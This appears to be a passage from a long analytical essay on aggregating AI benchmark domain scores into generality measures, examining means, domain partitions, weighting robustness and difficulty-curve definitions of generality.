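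Fourati's other evidence is weaker. The correlations behind the g factor don't show that each human ability is necessary for the rest. Fourati also notes that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles, which is closer to the model's coherence score of 24% than to 58%. But percentages on different tests aren't comparable in this way. GPT-5.1 scored 94% on one mathematics test and 1% on another, so almost any overall score would be close to the result on some benchmark.

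The argument against a strict mean is that a tool can sometimes supply a missing ability. For example, a coding agent with no lasting memory can save notes to a file and read them the next day.

*A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions" and says they create a "brittle illusion" of generality. Its main example is giving a model a very long input, such as an entire codebase, in place of stored memories. According to the paper, this takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. The paper also says that searching a database is no substitute for learning from private experience.

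Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools. They argue that developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together, and that testing the model alone is a poor way to predict how the product will perform. They accept the awkward consequence that the same model becomes more intelligent when someone builds better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. At a minimum, they want the human comparison group to have the same tools as the AI system.

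Both positions are reasonable, depending on the purpose of the score. Someone hiring an agent to maintain software needs to know whether it can still access yesterday's decisions, and a working notes file is as good as memory for that. A researcher studying what the model itself has learned should exclude the notes. The choice affects the score far more under a strict mean. If notes earned GPT-5 a score of 30% in long-term memory storage, allowing them would add 3 points to its arithmetic mean and about 30 to its coherence score.

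According to Reynolds, whether strength in one domain may offset weakness in another depends on what the score is for. A weighted sum can be acceptable as a description, but not when the work has a requirement that nothing else can replace. In Reynolds's example, a law firm uses an AI system to draft legal memos, and a final memo that cites a source nobody can find is a failure no matter how well the system does elsewhere.

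That seems a better approach than looking for one correct exponent. A firm that knows which abilities its work requires can set a minimum for each and average the rest. A general description has no such list, so a strict mean can be as misleading as a lenient one. A model that scored 24% in every domain would have a coherence score of 24%, the same as GPT-5. On the harmonic mean, a model that scored 1% in every domain would beat GPT-5, which has full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing.

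### A three-point version

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) combines its coarse domain scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 as

generality = ½ · (average of the four cognitive domains) + ½ · (sensory and motor score)

The four cognitive domains are quantitative knowledge, reasoning, visual processing and language. Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychological experiments, scores 0 in visual processing and 1 in the other three, so its cognitive average is 0.75. It also scores 0 in the fifth domain, sensory and motor abilities. Its generality is the average of 0.75 and 0, which is 0.375. If all five domains counted equally, it would be 0.6.

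An evaluator can fill in this scale in minutes, without testing the model on hundreds of questions. But averaging the points assumes that partial coverage is worth half of full coverage, and the framework doesn't define how well a model must perform to cover a domain. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would probably both get 1 for language, although their scores for reading and writing in *A Definition of AGI* are 60% and 100%.

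The weights affect the score even more. The framework gives half the total to sensory and motor abilities because it is meant to judge how closely a system resembles human cognition, in which the body plays a central part. As a result, a robot with full sensory and motor abilities but no cognitive ones would score 0.5, higher than Centaur and the same as a chatbot that covered all four cognitive domains. That ranking might suit a study of human-like minds, but most users of AI would find it strange.

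LAPITHS also leaves memory out of its generality score and covers it under a separate measure of how closely a system matches human performance. Memory pulls GPT-5's coherence score down to 24%, but it would not affect the model's generality score in LAPITHS.

### Publishing the profile

The disagreement over GPT-5 is possible only because *A Definition of AGI* published all ten domain scores. Fourati could calculate a new total from them without testing either model again. Nobody could have calculated the geometric mean, changed the weights or noticed the zero score from the 57% total alone.

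Supporters of different ways to total domain scores agree that a total should not be reported alone. *A Definition of AGI* recommends reporting the profile of domain scores alongside the AGI score, because a simple sum can hide a critical failure. Fourati wants developers to report the arithmetic mean with a coherence score, and says that no single number can fully capture general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues, who do not combine the scores into a total, want each score to come with an estimate of its uncertainty.

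A profile of domain scores takes up more room than a total and doesn't always produce a ranking, which is often the correct result. If Model A is better at mathematics and Model B is better at language and vision, a buyer who needs only one of those abilities can choose a model without deciding how much the others count. A single number is still useful for tracking progress over time or applying a legal cut-off, provided the evaluator states which type of mean, weights and rules on tool use were used.

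A profile of domain scores can also hide differences on individual questions. Reynolds describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers added irrelevant material to benchmark questions. Across 32 combinations of model and benchmark, the median change in the average score was under one percentage point, but scores on individual questions typically moved by an average of nearly seven points, because gains on some questions cancelled out losses on others. Two versions of a model can therefore have the same domain score while succeeding on different questions, which is another reason to keep the question-level results.

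If there is room for only one line, it should give both the total and the lowest domain score. For GPT-5 in October 2025, that line would be 57% overall and 0% for long-term memory storage.

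## Testing how far the result depends on the partition

When the three domains are mathematics, language and vision, Model B scores higher than Model A on every mean. If the evaluator instead treats each of the six tasks as its own domain, Model A leads on the arithmetic and geometric means, even though both models' answers are the same.

| Mean | Model A, three domains | Model B, three domains | Model A, six domains | Model B, six domains |
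|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.600 | 0.633 | 0.683 | 0.633 |
| Geometric | 0.565 | 0.632 | 0.646 | 0.632 |
| Harmonic | 0.535 | 0.630 | 0.610 | 0.630 |

Both partitions are defensible, since mathematics can count as one school subject or as several separate skills.

### How much each task counts

An arithmetic mean of domain scores is also a weighted average of task scores. In a domain with n tasks, each task contributes 1/n of the domain's score. With k domains, each domain contributes 1/k of the total. A task's effective weight, its share of the final score, is therefore

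effective weight = 1 / (k · n)

| | Three domains | Six domains |
|---|---|---|
| Each mathematics task | 1/9 | 1/6 |
| Each language task | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| The vision task | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| All mathematics tasks together | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Going from three domains to six raises the share of mathematics from a third to a half and halves the share of vision. Model A is 0.3 ahead on every mathematics task and 0.2 behind on every other task. If m is the combined weight of the mathematics tasks, Model A's lead is

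0.3m − 0.2(1 − m) = 0.5m − 0.2

which is positive when m is above 0.4. Model A ranks first on the arithmetic mean if mathematics makes up more than 40% of the score, and Model B ranks first if it makes up less. People can argue about that percentage directly, which is easier than arguing about whether geometry is "really" a domain.

The partition affects an arithmetic mean only through the sizes of the domains. Suppose an evaluator pairs geometry with naming objects, because both involve shapes, and pairs arithmetic with algebra and the two language tasks with each other. Every task then has a weight of 1/6, and the scores are 0.683 and 0.633, the same as with six domains. When all domains are the same size, the result is the plain average over tasks. An evaluator could require equal-sized domains to remove the effect of the partition, but each kind of task would then count in proportion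 to the number of such tasks on the list.

The formula is exact only for the arithmetic mean, because the geometric and harmonic means give extra influence to a model's weak domains. Model A's low scores in language and vision keep it behind on the harmonic mean even when mathematics has half the weight.

Evaluators often set effective weights without meaning to. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) points out that an equal average of its 12 benchmarks gives pointing at objects 2/12 of the weight and spatial reasoning about video 1/12, because two of the benchmarks test pointing. *FinTrace* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial tasks, averages nine measures equally. A language model rates six of them and fixed algorithms calculate the other three, so the model's ratings make up 67% of the score.

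### When regrouping can't change the ranking

Some rankings survive any choice of weights. Suppose Model X scores xₜ on task t and Model Y scores yₜ. The weights wₜ are zero or more and add up to 1. The difference between the two weighted means is

Σ wₜ · (xₜ − yₜ)

If X is at least as good as Y on every task, no term in the sum is negative, so X can't rank below Y.

The converse also holds. Suppose X is worse than Y on one task by an amount d. Give that task a weight of 1 − ε and divide the small remainder, ε, among the other tasks. Scores run from 0 to 1, so X's lead on any other task is at most 1, and the difference is at most

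−(1 − ε) · d + ε

This is negative whenever ε is smaller than d / (1 + d), so X ranks below Y even though every task still has some weight. A ranking by weighted mean therefore holds under every weighting only if the leader scores at least as high on every task.

Economists face the same problem with indices of national development, which combine measures such as income and life expectancy. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009), in *Rank robustness of composite indices*, call a comparison robust if no set of weights within an agreed range reverses it. Using data from the United Nations' Human Development Index, they find that some country rankings are fully robust to the weights and others are quite fragile.

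When the list of tasks is fixed, no grouping can give a task an effective weight above 1/2. If there are several domains, each has at most half the total weight, and if there is only one, all its tasks share the weight equally. A model that trails on only one task therefore stays ahead overall under every partition if its lead on each of the other tasks is larger than its deficit on that one. For example, a lead of 0.3 on each of five tasks always outweighs a deficit of 0.2 on the sixth.

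Models A and B are too closely matched for that. There are 203 ways to partition six tasks, and ten of them keep tasks from different subjects in separate domains. The table gives the arithmetic means for those ten.

| Mathematics domains | Language domains | Partitions of this kind | Weight of mathematics | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% | 0.600 | 0.633 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 25% | 0.575 | 0.650 |
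| 2 | 1 | 3 | 50% | 0.675 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 40% | 0.640 | 0.640 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 60% | 0.720 | 0.620 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.683 | 0.633 |

Across the ten partitions, Model A's score ranges from 0.575 to 0.720, and Model B's from 0.620 to 0.650. Model B's range is much narrower because its task scores are more even. Model A leads in five partitions, Model B in two, and they tie in three. Model A leads more often mainly because the list has three mathematics tasks, and three tasks can be split in more ways than two, so these counts are not odds.

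### What happens on real benchmarks

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare a multi-task benchmark to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. They measure diversity by how much the models' rankings differ between tasks, from 0 if every task gives the same ranking to close to 1 if the rankings are random. They measure sensitivity by how much the overall ranking can change after changes that leave the ranking on each task intact.

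For benchmarks that average scores, they replace some of a task's answer key with random answers. This shrinks the differences between models on that task, which affects the overall ranking as giving the task less weight would. An algorithm then searches for the pattern of noise that disrupts the ranking most. The table gives the results for two older tests of language understanding, GLUE and SuperGLUE, and for the top 100 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that averaged six tests.

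| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models that change order | Largest move, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

Zhang and Hardt tested seven benchmarks of this type and found a correlation of 0.96 between diversity and the share of pairs that change order. This is a particular problem for generality scores, because measuring breadth requires a set of tasks in which different models do well on different tasks.

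The percentages in the table are worst cases, calculated by letting one task have up to 100 times the weight of another. The most lopsided partition of six tasks, with five in one domain and one in the other, produces a ratio of only five. Even when the ratio was limited to two, the worst weighting reversed 13% of the pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and one model moved about 45 places out of a possible 99. That weighting isn't extreme, though it may not correspond exactly to any partition.

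Zhang and Hardt also divided ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, into 20 random groups of image categories and treated each group as a task. The ranking barely depended on how much each group counted, because all 20 groups test much the same skill.

Ranking models by how often they beat each other, instead of by their scores, creates a different problem, because adding a model can change how the others rank. In one of the paper's examples, two of three models tie with 10 wins each over nine tasks. A fourth model then joins and loses to one of the tied models on six tasks and to the other on all nine. This breaks the tie, even though the original three keep the same order on every task. Zhang and Hardt connect this to Arrow's impossibility theorem, a 1951 result showing that no voting system based on rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, including that adding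 a candidate shouldn't change the order of the others.

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, tried milder changes on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which has six tests and 4,576 models. They drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the tests. The leader changed in 38% of the draws, and 23 different models reached first place. When the weights were drawn close to equal, the leader still changed in 12% of draws.

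Scores on two of the six tests, BBH and MMLU-Pro, have a correlation of 0.96 across the models, so an equally weighted average counts nearly the same result twice. Removing MMLU-Pro reversed the order of only about 3% of model pairs, but the top model fell to fourth place.

Several 2026 benchmarks gave more stable rankings. *GENEB* (2026), which tests 40 models of genetic sequences, is the closest parallel to the choice between three domains and six. Its 100 tasks fall into 13 categories, and averaging over tasks gave almost the same order as averaging over categories, with a rank correlation of 0.988. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment banking work, tripling the weight of any one category never moved a model by more than one place. Reweighting *NFTBench* (2026), which tests agents on blockchain programs, left the top three unchanged but moved the fourth-placed model to sixth.

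A ranking can be stable overall even if the order of closely matched entries is not. *Right Family, Wrong Skill* (2026) compares methods for finding the right set of instructions for an AI agent. As with the 40% threshold for mathematics, the leader depends on the weights, even though every prediction stays the same. One method leads when a certain kind of query has no weight, and another leads when that kind has half the weight or more.

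*What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (2026) compares methods for diagnosing software failures, checking each method's average lead against how much that lead varies between parts of the system. Leads larger than the variation held on every part, and most smaller leads reversed on at least one. The same check can be applied to Model A, whose lead is 0.05 with six domains but ranges from −0.2 to 0.3 on individual tasks. An evaluator could see from those figures alone that the ranking might change if the tasks were regrouped.

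### Whether any grouping is privileged

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that similarity means little until someone says which properties matter, because any two things have some properties in common. For example, geometry is like algebra in that both require proof, and like naming objects in that both require recognizing shapes. Goodman preferred the term "relevant kinds" to "natural kinds" because people sort things for a purpose. On this view, an evaluator can choose a partition that suits a purpose, but nothing about the tasks makes one partition correct.

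A rival view is that some groupings are less arbitrary than others because they support better predictions. If a model's algebra score predicts its geometry score well and its translation score badly, grouping algebra with geometry reflects something about the model. A domain containing every task whose name starts with "s" would be useless for prediction.

The evidence supports part of this view. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models can use software functions, has 20 categories. Sha and Zhao combined the categories with similar results and got seven groups. Simple function calls in Python, Java and JavaScript are three separate categories, but models that do well in one usually do well in the others. Counting them as three domains seems plainly worse than counting them as one.

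But the groupings that predict best often differ from the ones people would choose. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks and finds that a shared scoring method, in which a language model judges the answers, predicts similar results better than a shared label for the concept tested. A partition chosen only for prediction might therefore group tests by how evaluators scored them.

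Predictive groupings also depend on which models are included. Sha and Zhao report a correlation of about 0.5 between a mathematics test and a multi-step reasoning test across all 4,576 models, but −0.64 across 188 better-known ones.

The predictive view is right that some partitions are better than others, and Goodman's view is right that "better" depends on a purpose. But even a perfect partition wouldn't determine how much weight each domain should get. Chemists' division of matter into elements is about as objective as any classification, but it isn't a reason to count each element equally in an average. Similarly, proof that mathematics is a single natural domain wouldn't show that it deserves a third of a generality score. Dhar and colleagues hope to avoid the problem by arranging tasks by difficulty instead of by domain.

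### Agreeing on one partition

The simplest remedy is for evaluators to agree on a partition and use it for every model. Scores from different laboratories would then be comparable, and nobody could choose the domains after seeing the results. Statisticians who track consumer prices similarly choose a fixed basket of goods, which is more useful than letting each shop choose its own.

Agreeing on a partition makes the choice public, but it is still arbitrary. With three domains, an improvement of 0.1 in naming objects raises the total by 0.033, while the same improvement in arithmetic raises it by 0.011. Developers who want a higher score would have a reason to work on naming objects first, even if their users need arithmetic.

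An agreed total can also be a poor summary of its parts. Sha and Zhao prove that if two tests have a correlation of r across a set of models, no total that gives both of them positive weight can have a correlation above

√((1 + r) / 2)

with both. For the two tests with a correlation of −0.64, the limit is 0.42. Everyone could agree on how to combine them, and the total would still say little about a model's result on at least one of them.

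### Reporting a range

Evaluators can instead calculate the score under several partitions and publish the lowest and highest results. Model A would get 0.575 to 0.720 and Model B 0.620 to 0.650. Overlapping ranges are a sign that the ranking may depend on the partition, but not proof, because two models' scores can rise and fall together. Their ranges could overlap even if one model led by 0.01 under every partition. Evaluators should therefore also publish the range of the gap between the models. Model A's lead over Model B ranges from −0.075 to 0.100.

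Some benchmarks already do a version of this. *MMTEB* (2025), which tests how well models represent the meaning of text in many languages, reports one average over all its tasks and another that accounts for task categories. *UnityBench-Mini3D* (2026), which tests agents that build video games, gives each system's best and worst rank under five scoring rules. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) replaces single ranks with ranges that reflect how much a model's rank varies between tasks.

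Deciding which partitions to include is difficult. If evaluators allow all of them, few models will have a clear lead, but if they allow only two or three, the range can look reassuringly narrow. Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, suggest agreeing on a minimum and maximum weight for each component, which is often easier than agreeing on an exact weight. For example, Model B leads throughout if mathematics can have between 20% and 35% of the total weight, but if it can have up to 50%, the ranking depends on the exact weight.

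*HandWorldBench* (2026) shows that this approach can still settle most comparisons. It tests models that generate video of hands manipulating objects, and its score combines six categories. When each category's weight could vary between 1/12 and 1/4, 47 of the 55 pairs of models kept the same order under every weighting, and the top model stayed first. Evaluators could publish those 47 comparisons with some confidence and mark the other eight as undecided.

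### Nesting domains

Under a nested scheme, evaluators fix the weights of a few broad domains and divide each weight among that domain's subdomains. If mathematics has a third of the total weight, splitting it into arithmetic, algebra and geometry gives each of them a ninth. Model A stays at 0.600 and Model B at 0.633, and the reversal disappears.

Subdivision can still change the total a little. Suppose an evaluator divides mathematics into two parts, arithmetic and algebra with geometry, and splits the domain's weight of 1/3 equally between them. Arithmetic then has a weight of 1/6, while algebra and geometry have 1/12 each. If a model is much better at arithmetic than at algebra and geometry, its total rises. The change can't be larger than the weight of the broad domain multiplied by the gap between the model's best and worst tasks in it. With a weight of 1/3 and a gap of 0.3, the total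 can change by at most 0.1.

Evaluators still have to choose the weights of the broad domains and the boundaries between them, including whether language and vision are separate at the top level. Progress in AI can also force them to revise these choices. If they add hearing as a fourth broad domain with equal weight, the weight of each of the others falls from a third to a quarter, and Model A and Model B may change places depending on how well each handles sound.

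### Giving similar domains less weight

Ecologists have a similar problem when they measure biodiversity. Six species of barnacle are less varied than a barnacle, an oak, a wolf, a mushroom, a beetle and an eagle, but a simple count of species gives six in both cases. Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring diversity*, give a family of formulas that take similarity into account. In the simplest one,

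diversity = Σ pᵢ / (Σ Zᵢⱼ · pⱼ)

pᵢ is the share of the community that belongs to species i, and Zᵢⱼ is the similarity between species i and j, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. The inner sum runs over every species j, including i itself, and measures how common species like i are. A species adds most to diversity when few others resemble it. The result is an "effective number" of species. Six equally common species with nothing in common give 6, and six identical ones give 1.

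These formulas are much less sensitive to how biologists classify species. In one example from Leinster and Cobbold, a species making up 60% of a community turns out to be two equally common species. A measure based on the most dominant species doubles from 1.67 to 3.33 if it treats the two as entirely different, but rises only to about 1.75 if their similarity is set at 0.9.

The same idea gives weights for domains. Start with the six tasks as six domains, and suppose that tasks in the same subject have a similarity of 0.8 and tasks in different subjects have a similarity of 0. For each task, add up its similarity to all six tasks, counting 1 for itself. The sum is 2.6 for a mathematics task, 1.8 for a language task and 1 for the vision task. Each task's weight is proportional to 1 divided by its sum:

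mathematics: 3 × 1/2.6 = 1.15

language: 2 × 1/1.8 = 1.11

vision: 1 × 1/1 = 1

These add up to 3.26, so the six tasks count as about 3.26 distinct domains. Mathematics has 1.15/3.26, or 35%, of the weight, which is below the 40% required for Model A to lead, so Model B leads.

| Similarity within a subject | Effective number of domains | Weight of mathematics | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
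| 0 | 6.00 | 50% | 0.683 | 0.633 |
| 0.4 | 4.10 | 41% | 0.638 | 0.635 |
| 0.8 | 3.26 | 35% | 0.611 | 0.634 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 33% | 0.600 | 0.633 |

A similarity of 0 gives the result for six domains, and a similarity of 1 gives the result for three. Values in between give intermediate results, so slightly changing the estimate of how similar algebra and geometry are no longer makes the score jump. But someone still has to choose the similarity, and the ranking reverses at about 0.44.

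Leinster and Cobbold encounter this problem when comparing butterflies in the Ecuadorian rainforest. If all species count as equally different, butterflies in the canopy are at least as diverse as those nearer the ground. If species in the same genus have a similarity of 0.5, the butterflies nearer the ground are more diverse on most of the measures. Leinster and Cobbold admit that 0.5 is arbitrary, but reply that diversity is subjective because it depends on which characteristics people care about. This flexibility, which they see as an advantage, helps a researcher with a clear purpose more than a regulator who needs every company to get the same answer.

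Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, apply this kind of weighting to 148 benchmarks and 354 versions of AI models. They use a program to estimate the similarity of two benchmarks from their written descriptions. They tested the method by adding copies of benchmarks already on the list, which should ideally change nothing. Models moved by 0.63 places on average, compared with 1.95 under equal weights. The method also helped when they paraphrased the descriptions of the copies.

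Lin and Lin used the overall ranking to predict how models would rank on benchmarks they had held back, and found no clear difference in accuracy between similarity weights and equal weights. This suggests that similarity weighting protects against duplicates more than it improves the picture of the models.

Missing results cause another problem, because developers had reported only about 10% of the possible scores in the collection. If five similar benchmarks share one domain's worth of weight and a developer reports only one of them, that domain barely counts for the developer's model. In some tests this made similarity weights worse than equal ones. Lin and Lin fixed this problem by calculating the weights separately for each model, using only the benchmarks its developer reported, but two models can then have different weights for the same benchmark.

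Perfect protection against near-copies may be impossible. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, consider three reasonable requirements:

- Tasks in symmetrical positions get equal weights.
- Nearly identical tasks get nearly equal weights.
- Adding near-copies of a task hardly changes the combined weight of the group.

They show that no rule can always meet all three. They keep the first two and relax the third so that only tasks very different from the copy must keep their weights. Their method also requires the evaluator to supply a measure of distance between tasks.

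### How a developer could exploit the choice

If developers could choose the partition, Model A's developer would count arithmetic, algebra and geometry as three domains and combine language and vision into a fourth. Model A would then score 0.792 and Model B 0.617. Model B's developer would keep mathematics as one domain and split everything else, which would give Model B 0.650 and Model A 0.575. Both developers could publish all their domain scores, and every figure would be correct.

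Readers can detect this if the developer has to publish the effective weight of each task. Otherwise, a neutral-sounding description such as "four domains, equally weighted" can hide the fact that mathematics makes up 75% of the score. A nested scheme also gives some protection, because splitting mathematics no longer increases its share.

Developers can still train for whatever partition the evaluator picks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tests a developer would have to include in a model's training data to put it at the top of a leaderboard. It assumes that training on a test can raise the model to first place on that test. With 4,507 models and 24 reasoning tests, the typical model would need to train on 13 tests if the leaderboard averaged scores, and 22 if it ranked models by how often they beat the others.

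Ranking by wins therefore looks safer, but it has the problem that Zhang and Hardt found. A company could release extra models that always lose to its main model but sometimes beat its rival, which would raise the main model's rank without new training. An evaluator who ranks by wins should keep both the list of competing models and the list of domains fixed.

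## Measuring generality without fixing domains

Nested domains, similarity weights and published ranges limit how much the division into domains affects a score, but someone still has to define the domains. Two other approaches are meant to avoid this. One sorts task instances by difficulty, and the other looks for a single factor behind models' scores on many different tests.

### Success up to a certain difficulty

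A fully general model would solve every task instance up to some level of difficulty, whatever the domain, and fail above it. Similarly, someone who can lift 40 kilograms can usually lift anything lighter, whether a suitcase or a bag of cement. Dhar and colleagues credit this way of measuring generality to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, who published it in 2021.

The measure starts from a difficulty curve, where ψ(h) is the success rate at difficulty h:

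capability Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

mean difficulty of successes H = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh / Ψ

spread S = √(Ψ · (2H − Ψ))

generality = 1 / S

Capability (Ψ) is the area under the curve of success rate against difficulty. If a model solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder, its capability is 2 and the mean difficulty of its successes (H) is 1. The spread is zero because 2H equals Ψ. Any other curve with the same area has fewer successes below difficulty 2 and some above it, which raises both the mean difficulty and the spread.

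Because 1/S can be infinite, there is also a normalised version that runs from −1 to 1:

normalised generality = 1 − S² / (Ψ · (q − Ψ))

where q is the highest difficulty on the scale. The table compares four invented agents on difficulties from 0 to 4. An agent can be a person, an animal or a program.

| Agent | Ψ | H | S | 1/S | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 2 and nothing harder | 2 | 1 | 0 | infinite | 1 |
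| Success falls steadily from 100% at 0 to nothing at 4 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.15 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Solves half the instances at every difficulty | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Solves everything above 2 and nothing easier | 2 | 3 | 2.83 | 0.35 | −1 |

All four agents have the same capability, but their generality ranges from the highest possible to the lowest. Conversely, an agent that solves everything up to difficulty 1 is exactly as general as one that solves everything up to 3, though less capable. Evaluators therefore need to report both capability and generality.

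An earlier version, in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), used the variation in an agent's results within each difficulty level. That works for the first three agents, but the fourth also has no variation within any level, so it would count as infinitely general even though it fails all the easy tasks, a problem the 2021 formula corrects.

These formulas don't use domains. If an evaluator moves geometry out of mathematics, the difficulty curve stays the same, so regrouping alone can't reverse a ranking the way it did with Models A and B.

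### Results for people, animals and programs

In one experiment, 496 people attempted 23 mazes, each time looking for the route that collected the most dots. Their mean normalised generality was 0.31. About 13% scored below zero, which means they failed more on the easier mazes than on the harder ones. The correlation between capability and generality was 0.03, so people who could solve harder mazes were about as consistent as the others.

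No single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance in the maze results, yet some individuals had very high generality. A g-factor analysis would not have identified them because it describes a whole population.

In another experiment, 48 people and 12 programs had to predict the next letter or fill in a missing one in 35 series of letters. A series counted as harder if a computer program had to be longer or slower to produce it. People had a mean normalised generality of 0.45. Two programs that looked for arithmetic patterns had high capability but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series that followed those patterns but failed on simple ones that didn't. The generality measure detected this specialisation without a list of domains.

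A third experiment compared people, macaque monkeys and six neural networks at recognising objects. An image appeared for a tenth of a second, and then the participant chose which of two objects it had shown. People had the highest capability and the highest generality, and the correlation between the two across the eight groups was 0.92. But the images covered a narrow range of difficulty. An agent that does well on nearly all of them tends to have a steep curve at the end of the scale, which makes it look general.

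### How the choice moves to difficulty

Ten rats got low generality scores on a memory test. Each rat had to tell a new smell from ones it had already encountered, and difficulty was the number of smells it had to remember, up to 71. Most of the rats did about equally well at every difficulty. This may be because their memories were unreliable or because the number of smells has little to do with how hard the test is for a rat, and the generality score can't distinguish between these explanations.

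Researchers also tested the measure on 419 programs that identify the species of an iris from the length and width of its petals and sepals. They scored the difficulty of each of the 150 flowers in two ways. One was the share of its ten most similar flowers that belong to a different species, and the other was the number of steps a decision tree needs to classify it.

| Measure of difficulty | Most general program | Most capable program |
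|---|---|---|
| Similar flowers from other species | NBTree, a kind of decision tree | A neural network |
| Steps in a decision tree | A support vector machine | A linear discriminant |

The programs gave the same answers in both rows. Both difficulty measures are reasonable, but they rank different programs first on both generality and capability. The evaluator no longer has to choose a partition, but the choice of difficulty measure can matter just as much.

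Agreeing on which instances are harder isn't enough to determine which agent is more general either, because the result also depends on the spacing between difficulty levels. Suppose Agent P solves everything up to difficulty 1, half the instances from 1 to 2, and nothing harder. Agent R solves everything up to 3, half the instances from 3 to 3.6, and nothing harder. For curves of this shape, the spread is half the width of the range where the agent is inconsistent. P's spread is 0.5 and R's is 0.3, so R is more general because it has the smaller spread.

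Now suppose the evaluator squares every difficulty. The instances stay in the same order, but P's inconsistent range becomes 1 to 4 and R's becomes 9 to 12.96. The spreads are then 1.5 for P and 1.98 for R, so P becomes the more general model. The ranking by normalised score also reverses.

Difficulty is easiest to define within one kind of task. For example, a longer series or a more cluttered picture is usually harder. There is no obvious way to tell whether translating a sonnet is harder than finding a route through a large maze. Each of the five experiments above used a single kind of task, so none of them tests the measure across different kinds, where a generality score would be most useful.

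Evaluators can put instances on a common scale of difficulty by counting how many agents solve each one, and researchers have used other agents' results to set difficulties in more varied settings, such as collections of video games. But the scale depends on which agents took part. If most of them were good at mathematics and poor at translation, mathematics would count as easy and translation as hard. A model with the same strengths would look general, and one with the opposite strengths would look erratic.

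*Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) argues that a valid measure of difficulty has to be specific to each agent, because specialists find different problems hard and a measure that ignores the agent is therefore ambiguous. An agent-specific measure may help a group decide which member should take on a problem, but it would make a generality score uninformative. Every agent would succeed on instances that are easy for it and fail on those that are hard for it, so every agent would score as general.

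ADeLe's demand levels avoid some of these problems because they come from written rubrics instead of other models' results. But ADeLe rates each question on 18 scales, and the 2021 measure needs a single scale. Combining the 18 would mean deciding how much each ability counts, which is close to choosing weights for domains.

### Specialists and coin flips

The third agent in the earlier table solves half the instances at every difficulty. It could be a specialist that solves everything in half the domains and nothing in the rest, or an agent that succeeds at random half the time in every domain. Both would have a difficulty curve that is flat at 0.5, so their capability, spread and generality would be identical.

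The specialist is completely dependable in half the domains, so a user who knows which ones can use it safely there, whereas the random agent isn't dependable in any domain.

An evaluator could tell the specialist from the random agent by repeating each question. The specialist would get the same questions right every time, while the random agent's successes would fall on different questions each time. This would show that the specialist's failures follow a pattern, but not what the pattern is. The evaluator would have to sort the questions by subject to find out that the specialist can do algebra but can't translate.

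The mix of subjects still affects the score, because ψ(h) is an average over all the instances at a given difficulty. If half the instances at each difficulty are mathematics, a specialist that solves every mathematics problem and nothing else has a spread of 2 and a generality of 0.5. If 90% are mathematics, its spread falls to 1.2 and its generality rises to 0.83. On a test with only mathematics, its generality would be infinite.

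The normalised score is 0 for both the 50% and the 90% mix. Normalising removes the increase, but it also gives the same score to a specialist in half the test and one that covers nine tenths of it. An evaluator who avoids a partition therefore still has to decide how much of each kind of task to include.

### Dhar and colleagues' two definitions

Dhar and colleagues don't think their first definition, an average score over a range of tasks, is enough on its own, because equal averages can hide different failures. Their second definition uses the difficulty curve. It is 1/S, as in the 2021 measure, but with a different formula for the spread:

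S² = ∫ (h − H)² · ψ(h) dh

This is a variance without the usual division by the total, Ψ. It measures how far an agent's successes lie from their average difficulty, whereas the 2021 formula measures how far the curve is from a clean drop.

For an agent that solves everything up to difficulty a and nothing harder, the new formula gives S² = a³/12. Raising a from 2 to 4 therefore increases the spread S from 0.82 to 2.31 and reduces generality from 1.22 to 0.43, even though the agent can still do everything it could do before and can now solve harder tasks too.

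| Agent, on difficulties 0 to 4 | 2021 spread | 2021 generality | Dhar and colleagues' spread | Dhar and colleagues' generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 2 | 0 | infinite | 0.82 | 1.22 |
| Solves everything up to 4 | 0 | infinite | 2.31 | 0.43 |
| Solves half at every difficulty | 2 | 0.50 | 1.63 | 0.61 |
| Solves only instances above 2 | 2.83 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 1.22 |

The formula gives a lower score to an agent that solves every instance on the test than to one that solves half of them. It also gives the same score to an agent that solves only the easy half of the scale and one that solves only the hard half. An agent that solved only instances with difficulty between 3 and 3.5 would have a generality of 9.8, far above every score in the table, although Dhar and colleagues write that a small spread means success on the easier tasks followed by a clean decline.

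Dividing by Ψ would make S² a true variance, but it wouldn't solve the problem. The perfect agent and the one that solves half would then tie, and the agent that stops at difficulty 2 would still beat both. The simplest correction is to use the 2021 formula, which Dhar and colleagues say they are following. Their argument for looking at the shape of the curve doesn't depend on their version of the spread.

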